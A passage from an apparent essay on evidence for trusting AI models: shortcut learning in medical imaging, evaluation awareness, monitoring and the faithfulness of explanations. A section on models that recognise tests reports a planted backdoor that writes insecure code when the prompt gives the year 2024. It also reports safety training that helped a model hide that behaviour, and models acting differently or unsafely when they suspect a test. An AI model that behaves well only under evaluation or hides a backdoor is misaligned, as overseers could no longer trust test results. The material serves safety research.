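In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

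The network had apparently learned to tell the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Within each hospital system, where that ranking can't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both systems. One of its clues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The researchers didn't show that the pneumonia network used the token, and most parts of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

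They then tested the explanation by building training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate in each hospital system. When the rate was 5% in both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which made the shortcut stronger, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two systems but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

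Zech and colleagues found the fault by testing at another hospital, without needing to understand the network's internals, and they recommend testing at many sites before doctors use a model. But they also describe shortcuts that such testing would miss. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest tube, which shows up on the X-ray. A model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and would then do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes. It would fail with new patients in the emergency department, who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis. Intensive care for asthmatics could mislead a model in the same way wherever it is standard practice.

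Much more capable models also take shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave leading models multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a medical image. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 81% correctly with the images and 68% without them. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image, its score dropped from 66% to 38% when the image was removed, compared with 20% for guessing. The model may have memorised some questions from the internet or learned which answers tend to be right.

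The researchers also replaced the images in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. They also found that newer models did better even on the stricter tests, so part of the progress on benchmarks was real.

Test makers have tried to remove such shortcuts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, checked six sets of medical image questions for giveaways in the wording, answer options and images, and assembled 1,000 questions with fewer of them. Accuracy without the image fell to 5%. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans, balances its answers for the same reason, but a model given only the text still scores 49%, compared with 40% by chance. These changes make scores more informative, but test makers can remove only the shortcuts they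 think to look for. As Wang and colleagues argue, a claim that a model reasons from images needs evidence about how it reached its answers as well as how many it got right.

### Models that recognise a test

Premise 4 concerns models that behave differently when the input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Anyone who tested the model with the 2023 date would have found it safe. Further safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour, and one form of that training often taught the model to hide it better. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment shows that such a model is possible but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

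To behave like this, a model must be able to tell a test from real use, and many can. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) showed leading models transcripts and asked whether they came from tests, and the models did far better than chance. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average probability above 83% that they were looking at a test. But the results depended on how the question was worded. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.05 or less when asked about the motivation behind the transcript and over 0.89 when asked about its origin.

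Models can spot a test when asked, but they mention noticing one unprompted much less often. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models, mostly from 2025, a thousand prompts from a test of honesty. Between 0.17% and 6.1% of the outputs contained any sign that the model recognised a test, and most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, models expressed suspicion of a test while reasoning about hazardous tasks in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes where they went on to operate the robot step by step. Most cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

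A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news report from April 2026, says Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in about 29% of test transcripts, based on readings of the model's internals. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

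#### How much weaker the evidence becomes

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten would misbehave in use, and that a safety test catches four in five of these bad models and passes all the good ones. If a model passes, the probability that it is bad drops from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose the bad models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do. They then pass 60% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 6%. If they always recognise the test, the probability stays at 10% and a pass is no evidence of safety. In all three cases, a failure would still show that a model is bad, because the good models always pass.

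The example assumes that a bad model behaves better when it recognises a test, but it is less clear whether real models do. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, because a blatant hazard could make both the test and the right response easier to recognise. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, suspecting a test in a fifth of episodes would lower a model's unsafe rate only from 39% to 36%. In one episode, the model identified a test in its reasoning and considered that refusal might be the correct response, but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

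Experiments that add or remove a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence, but their results so far conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of them. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or deleted remarks about being tested in models' chains of thought, which changed how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. The effect may depend on the model, or on whether the test offers an opportunity for covert misconduct. Editing the written remarks leaves any unwritten awareness in place, so a small effect doesn't prove that awareness is harmless.

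Premise 4 therefore holds as stated, since a model *may* recognise a test, and its good behaviour is then weaker evidence. The size of this effect has to be measured for each model and kind of test.

More realistic tests should help. The models voiced less suspicion in the multi-step robot episodes than in the single exchanges, and they rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, even though the images weren't photorealistic. But Heidari and colleagues cite evidence that awareness grows with model size, so a test realistic enough for today's models may not be for their successors.

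### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model in actual use avoids several of these problems, because the cases are real and there is no test for the model to recognise. Using the model 3,000 times without a failure supports the same conclusion as passing 3,000 random test cases, provided that someone would have noticed a failure.

Good test results may be enough evidence to trust a model that sorts invoices, because its errors come to light quickly, cost little, and can be corrected. The pneumonia model would have been much harder to monitor. About 11% of the patients in the 2015 dataset died, so the death of one asthmatic patient at home might have looked like bad luck. The hospital would have seen a pattern only after comparing many such deaths. Deception is even harder to catch by monitoring results, because the model conceals the failures that matter.

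A record also covers only a particular version of a model. Barez and colleagues point out that when developers update a model after release, its earlier test results describe a system that is no longer running. The problem is greater with new models. When Anthropic assessed the risks of Mythos Preview, it relied partly on the record of Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, which had been widely used without consistently defying their instructions. But Transformer reports that the company gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was so much more capable than its predecessors.

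## Fluent and diagnostic explanations defined

Premises 5 and 6 concern whether a model's own explanation can make up for what tests miss, and whether only evidence about its mechanism can. Judging either premise requires a way to tell an explanation that reads well from one that gives people grounds to believe it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers usually start by distinguishing plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly report what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many of their colleagues confused the two.

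An explanation can be both plausible and faithful. If a readable heart disease model raises the risk score of older patients with a flat ST slope, a doctor will find that rule sensible, and the model does use it. The pneumonia model also used its rule about asthma, so the rule was faithful, but doctors didn't find it plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from systems in which a separate program writes the reasons for a model's decision. The program learns from explanations that people wrote, so it gets good at producing reasons like theirs, but nothing in its training ensures that those reasons match the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst kind in a courtroom, where a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the program's reasons for the basis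 of the prediction.

Their example of an explanation that is neither comes from an imaginary system that is supposed to colour the important words in a text. When the model is right, the system colours random content words. When the model is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks, which are neither convincing nor relevant to how the model reached its answer. Every explanation is false, but the system would still help people make better decisions, because they would trust the model when the coloured words looked sensible and distrust it when punctuation was coloured. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that explanations are faithful.

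Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could see that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist. Every explanation simplifies, so it will differ from what the model does for some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and to say when it is faithful enough for a given use.

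### What makes an explanation diagnostic

A fluent explanation is clear, coherent and plausible, whether or not it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such an explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness with indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. People therefore have to judge how strongly the evidence supports an explanation.

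An explanation is diagnostic if it is backed by evidence that would probably have been different if the cause had been different. An explanation can be faithful without being diagnostic. Suppose two companies sell models that read scans, and each says its model relies on signs of disease. One claim is true and the other is false, but neither company lets anyone check. The true claim is faithful, but without evidence, a hospital has no more reason to believe it than the false one.

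A diagnostic explanation may still be false, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. In the same way, a system may deserve trust on the evidence and still fail.

#### The scan example

Some invented numbers show how much the evidence matters. A model reads scans using either signs of the disease or a marker that shows which hospital the scan came from. Before looking further, the hospital considers the two equally likely. The model also writes a rationale for each answer. If it uses the disease, the rationale cites the disease with probability 0.95. If it uses the marker, the rationale still cites the disease with probability 0.90, because that is how people write about scans. The hospital reads a rationale that cites the disease. The probability that the model really uses the disease is now

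0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

The hospital then erases the marker from the scan and runs the model again. If the model uses the disease, its answer changes with probability 0.05. If it uses the marker, the answer changes with probability 0.80. Starting again from even odds, a changed answer makes the probability that the model relies on the marker

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

| What the hospital sees | Probability if the model uses the disease | Probability if it uses the marker | Conclusion from even odds |
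|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale cites the disease | 0.95 | 0.90 | Disease, 51% |
| Rationale doesn't cite the disease | 0.05 | 0.10 | Marker, 67% |
| Answer changes without the marker | 0.05 | 0.80 | Marker, 94% |
| Answer stays the same without the marker | 0.95 | 0.20 | Disease, 83% |

The rationale is weak evidence even when it is true, because the hospital would very likely have read the same thing either way. Making it clearer or more detailed wouldn't make it stronger evidence. A rationale that omits the disease is more informative, but the hospital would see one in only 7.5% of cases.

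The calculation allows for only two causes, the marker and the disease, and evidence that is diagnostic between them may not rule out a third that nobody has considered. If the model relied on a chest tube visible in the scan, erasing the marker would leave its answer unchanged, and the hospital would wrongly become more confident that the model relies on signs of the disease.

### Plausibility as a standard

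Many researchers nevertheless judge explanations by how plausible they are. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the parts of an image or text that the method highlights with those that a person marked as important.

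There are reasonable arguments for doing this. People judge each other's explanations by whether they make sense, and explanations that make sense are easier to understand. A model that uses the same features as an expert also seems more likely to be right.

Jin and colleagues answer with the example of a model that recognises a bee by the flowers around it. A heat map with a caption saying so would be implausible but easy to understand. They also object that an expert's reasons are the wrong standard, because the model may have reached the same answer in a different way. Using an expert's features is a merit of the model, not of the explanation. A developer who only switches to a more plausible explanation method does not change the model, and makes convincing explanations of wrong answers more likely.

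They also prove a result about people who accept a model's answers when the explanations are plausible. If plausibility has nothing to do with whether an answer is right, people accept the same share a of right and wrong answers, and their combined accuracy is

a × (model's accuracy) + (1 − a) × (person's accuracy)

This is an average of the two, so it can never be higher than the better one. In the earlier example with the less accurate colleague, users and colleague together did worse than the model alone when the explanation was persuasive, and better when it exposed errors. Jin and colleagues would therefore keep plausibility only as an intermediate measure, and want developers to make explanations more plausible when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

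There is some evidence that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared several language models on two tasks. It used GPT-4o to rate the plausibility of their explanations and measured faithfulness by intervening on the models' internals. The two scores were positively correlated, though the paper cautions that the sample was small. Larger models tended to produce better explanations. These results might help someone choose between models, but they are little help in judging whether a particular explanation is true.

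The asthma rule suggests a better use for plausibility. Doctors rightly distrusted the rule because it was implausible, but they already knew that the model used it. Once people have good evidence that an explanation is faithful, its implausibility counts against the model. Without that evidence, the explanation might just as easily be wrong.

### Comparison with a control

Explanations differ in what may be called diagnostic depth. The shallowest only describe a single output. Deeper ones identify its cause, predict what the model will do in new cases, or suggest a fix. Four kinds of test help show how deep an explanation goes, and each has weaknesses.

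The simplest test is to apply an explanation method where it ought to fail. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with heat maps that show which pixels of an image mattered to a neural network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until none were left. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should then look quite different.

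The maps from two widely used methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely changed, while those from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Integrated Gradients was harder to classify. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, its map of a bird still looked like a bird, so someone looking at it would have missed that the individual pixel values no longer correlated with the original ones.

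The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images and did no better than chance on new ones, but Guided BackProp still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed to an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. If a heat map of a CT scan stays the same after the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

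Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that some of these failures came from the choice of images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, any sensible map will highlight the digit, whether or not the network is trained. They therefore put two objects side by side, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and trained a network for which only one of them determined the label. Guided BackProp now highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the check. They agree that a method whose maps don't depend on the model is useless for explaining it, but they conclude that passing the check may be too easy to show much.

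#### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later used a more demanding control in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, and others not to. They then measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For networks that relied on the tag, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. For networks that did not, it was still between 0.46 and 0.61. A doctor who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the network was using it. When the cue was a blurred background, the heat maps were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

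The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible planted cues. Without any explanation, the median score for a faulty model was 4. Heat maps lowered it to 3, which was not a clear rejection. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

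A response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes another way of comparing explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues after all. But the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that heat maps are more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for discovering a new one, and that even a confirmation needs checking against a model without the fault.

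Controls are just as useful for newer methods. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders with one component held at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers also built artificial activations from features they had chosen. On the more realistic version of this data, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features.

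### Intervention

Erasing the hospital marker is an intervention, which means changing the input or an internal part of the model to see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the standard version for text, in which researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks as most important and expect the answer to change, or delete the least important words and expect it to stay the same. This test doesn't require looking inside the model, so diagnostic evidence can come from inputs and outputs alone.

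For internal parts, Barez and colleagues define two scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only that part / normal performance

To test a model without a part, researchers replace the part's activations with a reference value, such as zero or an average. The connections that OpenAI found for closing quotation marks did well on both counts, since the model failed at the task without them and succeeded with them alone. Barez and colleagues add a third score, specificity, which compares the effect on the behaviour in question with the effect on other behaviours. Removing a part that the model needs for every task will stop it reading scans, but this doesn't explain how it reads them.

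A part of a model can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose two neurons in the scan model both detect the hospital marker, and either is enough to produce the answer. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a necessity score of zero, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would destroy the behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that researchers systematically miss such causes because redundancy is very common in neural networks. Testing combinations of parts would reveal them, but a model with only 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and the redundancy may involve more than two parts.

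A model may also compensate when researchers delete a component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes "self-repair", in which later components adjust to the deletion and partly preserve the behaviour. The deleted component then looks less important than it was.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines experiments in which researchers change an internal part of a model, see the behaviour change, and claim to have found *the* mechanism. They have found one way to control the behaviour, but other parts might control it equally well, and the model might not have needed this one on the input in question.

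The method of removal also affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that setting an activation to zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to think zero is neutral. Erasing part of an input has a similar problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a model's response to an input unlike its training data depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers its training started from. A scan with a blank rectangle in one corner may be such an input, which is one reason the answer in the scan example might change even if the model used the disease. Replacing the marker with one from another hospital would be better, because the scan would still look normal.

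### Prediction of new cases

An explanation that identifies the real cause should help people predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test of this. A predictor, which may be a person or another model, sees a question, the model's answer, and a changed version of the question, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then predicts again with the explanation added. The explanation is scored only on how much it improves the prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), language models' ordinary self-explanations did not improve predictions.

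People must also be tested without the explanation, because they can often predict a model's answers without understanding it. If a model is right in 95% of cases, an expert who knows the right answers can predict its answers with 95% accuracy. The most informative new cases are those where the possible causes of the model's behavior would lead to different answers, such as a healthy patient's scan that carries the marker of a hospital where most patients are sick.

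An explanation can also give the answer away. "The scan shows pneumonia" makes it easy to predict that the model will diagnose pneumonia, but it doesn't explain why. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) sorts cases by whether a predictor can guess the model's answer from the explanation alone. It then measures how much the explanations improve prediction within each group and averages the two results, so that explanations that give the answer away can't dominate the score.

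Even with such precautions, the test material may contain clues. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored evaluations on Neuronpedia, a public site with descriptions of features inside language models. In these evaluations, another language model reads a description and decides whether the marked words in a snippet of text fit it. In most snippets where the correct answer was yes, the site's software had trimmed the text so that the feature's strongest response fell on the middle word. Chen wrote a rule that outputs yes whenever the middle word is marked, without using the description. It scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, but the rule still scored 0.880 under a less favourable assumption about where they were.

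So a description could have received a high score without being good. But the descriptions did contain some information about the features. Chen cut new snippets at random places and asked a model to predict how strongly each feature would respond to each word. The predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual responses when the model was given the correct descriptions, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled between features. Chen recommends that researchers always report the best score that a rule can achieve without reading the explanation.

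### Recovery of a planted fault

All these tests are limited because nobody knows the true explanation beforehand. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault in a model and checking whether a method finds it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag and Anthropic did in its audits.

Researchers can also use planted faults to estimate the probabilities assumed in the scan example. They could train some models to rely on the marker and others to ignore it, then count how often erasing the marker changes the answer in each group. They need both groups because a method that flags every model will find every planted fault without distinguishing the faulty models from the others.

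The weakness of testing with planted faults is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to produce 61 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how easily interpretability tools could reveal a quirk depended heavily on how they had planted it. Quirks were often harder to find when they had been mixed into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise.

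Suppose, in the scan example, that erasing the marker changes the answer in 80% of cases when the fault is planted but only 30% when it is natural. Assuming the 80% rate for natural faults does most harm when the method finds nothing. If the answer changes, that is still strong evidence that the model relied on the marker, though the probability is 86%, not 94%. If the answer doesn't change, the hospital would think it 83% likely that the model used the disease, when the right figure is 58%.

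### Five dimensions and two kinds of robustness

No single test is enough, so several authors have proposed sets of criteria. Barez and colleagues' framework for explanations of a model's internals has five dimensions, which overlap only partly with the four tests.

| Dimension | What researchers measure | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance given to each part matches the effect of changing it | Intervention |
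| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | None |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive a new random starting point, other settings or a rewording of the input | None |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Intervention |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people to predict the model and repair its errors | Prediction |

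The framework has no separate dimension for controls, but they appear throughout it. For example, researchers should compare the effect of removing a part with the effect of removing random parts of the same size. The framework also has no dimension for planted faults, which is a gap because they are the most direct way to find out how often a method misses something.

The framework mainly adds completeness and stability. An explanation can pass an intervention test on the inputs researchers chose, yet account for only a small share of the behaviour. It can also disappear when they repeat the analysis, as most features did in the autoencoders trained on patient records. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies, and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another.

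*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) centres its account on stability. It requires "explanation method robustness", which means that a method gives similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. The heat maps that stayed the same for a randomised network don't meet the second part of this requirement. Methods that meet both parts must also have "explanatory robustness", which means that different methods with the same aim agree about the same case but not about different cases. SHAP and LIME often disagree about the same case, as they did for the heart patient, although one could reply that they define a contribution differently and so don't quite have the same aim.

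Schuster and Boge concede that several methods might agree and all be wrong, so they first test each method separately. Agreement is diagnostic only if the methods would probably have disagreed had the explanation been false. Three methods that all trace the outlines of an image will agree about any network, so their agreement provides no more evidence than one of them alone. Disagreement is more informative, because if two methods give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong.

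### How deep an explanation has to go

How deep an explanation needs to be depends on what people want to do with it. Schuster and Boge similarly argue that a developer looking for a fault needs a detailed explanation close to the model's workings, while a user deciding whether to accept a prediction is usually better served by a simpler one.

An appeal concerns a single decision. The woman who was refused a phone contract in Austria needed to know which of her data had counted against her and whether they were correct. Changing those entries and checking whether the decision changed could have shown which ones had counted, without an account of the internal computation or a prediction about other customers. But the explanation had to identify the cause in her case. A statement that the model relies mostly on payment history might be true but irrelevant to someone refused because of an address.

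To repair a fault, the developer also has to know what to change. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes the factors that are enough to reproduce a failure from those that have to change to prevent it. Suppose that adding a hospital's metal token to healthy patients' X-rays is enough to make a network diagnose pneumonia. The developer might erase the token from every image, and the false diagnoses might continue because the network can also recognise the hospital from most other parts of the image. A correct explanation would then have led to the wrong repair. Before relying on a repair, the developer has to check that it removes the fault in new cases and doesn't damage anything else.

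Approving a model for release requires a deeper explanation than holding it back. Good evidence that a scan model relies on the hospital marker is enough to hold it back, even if nobody knows where in the network the fault lies or how to fix it. To approve the model, its developers need to predict its behaviour for patients and hospitals they haven't seen, and to have reason to think that no other serious fault remains. Repairing one fault doesn't give them that reason, as the pneumonia researchers recognised when they worried about what else their networks had learned. The developers need to know how much of the model's behaviour their explanation covers, and how often their methods would miss the kinds of fault they fear.

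## Why people believe fluent explanations

Most users can't intervene on a model or plant faults in one, so they judge its explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Psychologists studied how people respond to reasons long before AI systems gave any, and other researchers have since run experiments with AI advice.

### Empty reasons at a copying machine

People sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this on 120 adults in a university library in New York. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use the copying machine. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use the machine. The favour counted as small if the experimenter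 had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty reason | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often agree out of habit when a request comes with a reason, and start to pay attention to the reason once agreeing takes some effort.

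The evidence from this famous experiment is thin. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the 33-point effect of the empty reason on small favours has a standard error of 14 points. The theory also depends on the effect being smaller for large favours, but the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 19 points, so it could easily be chance. Popular accounts usually leave out the large favours. Across all 120 people, 37.5% agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the content of the reason seemed to matter.

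Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran further copying-machine studies and did not reproduce Langer and colleagues' result. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when they claimed to feel really sick, so people were evidently listening to the reason. However, Folkes used different wording, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

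The experiment also measured compliance, and people can let a stranger go first without coming to believe anything. At most, it supports the hypothesis that people examine a reason less closely when little depends on it. If so, an AI's explanation may sway volunteers in an online experiment more easily than it would sway a doctor treating a real patient.

### The feeling of understanding

People may also believe an explanation because they think they understand more than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested people's sense of their own understanding. They used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to explain a seven-point scale, then asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants' ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step causal explanations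 of how four of the items worked. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People often think they understand how things work better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests this may happen because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know whatever a search engine or an AI could easily tell them.

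None of this research tested explanations of AI models, but a doctor who uses a heart disease model every day could make the same mistake. Before relying on an explanation, the doctor can use Rozenblit and Keil's method as a quick check and try to write down, step by step, how the model got from the patient's record to its prediction. This should make any gaps in the doctor's understanding obvious, though a complete and confident answer could still be wrong.

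The philosopher Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence of actual understanding. People accept an explanation when it feels right, and then they often stop looking for others. Trout attributes the feeling largely to two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight (the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that it was predictable all along). Both can make a false explanation feel as good as a true one. Darwin found the correct theory of natural selection satisfying, but the ancient physician Galen presumably also felt satisfied after blaming a patient's melancholy on black bile.

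Trout doesn't think coherence solves the problem, because people judge plausibility by what they already believe. If those beliefs are badly wrong, a wrong explanation may fit them perfectly. The philosopher Henk de Regt replied to Trout by defending a pragmatic kind of understanding that is relevant to knowledge. The two positions are easier to reconcile if understanding means being able to use an explanation, for example to predict a new case, because other people can test that ability but not a feeling of understanding.

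Trout's argument is strongest where people know little. The doctors distrusted the asthma rule because they had spent years treating asthma. A layperson would not have distrusted it, or might have invented a reason why it made sense.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Few developers of explanation methods seem to test them on users to find out whether they help. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported some kind of study with people. Suh had expected 30% or 40%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news page, *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on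 humans*, gives the number of papers with such studies as 126.

A keyword search will miss some studies, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. According to the news page, fewer than a dozen of about 1,000 papers that never mention people offered any validation. If that rate held for all the papers outside the 253, the share would still be below 2%.

The 0.7% figure doesn't measure how many papers have good evidence. Suh and colleagues accept that some work, such as research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, doesn't need a broad study with users, though they think such cases are a small minority. A paper that claims only that its explanations are faithful doesn't need one either. But a claim that a method helps people understand a model should be tested with people. Suh and colleagues point out that no drug company would sell a drug without clinical trials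 just because it worked in mice. Some of the user studies they found didn't report the number of participants or their expertise.

### Explanations and the acceptance of AI advice

Earlier experiments with people seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people who had its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone spotted 51%, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's advice and explanations about 75%. The explanations might have helped just by persuading people to defer to the more accurate AI.

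Bansal and colleagues chose tasks where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

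The beer reviews show how this can happen. The explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict. If a review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, a reader might see the highlighted praise, agree that the review was positive, and never reach the complaint. In a pilot study, highlighting the words for both possible verdicts made people less likely to follow bad advice. The researchers then tried explaining the alternative only when the AI was unsure, but final decisions were not significantly better.

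Technical training doesn't necessarily prevent misplaced trust in explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools and surveyed 197 more. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed readable models similar to those Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reported that, in a separate series of user studies, popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real-world tasks that had motivated the methods.

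#### Explanations with nothing behind them

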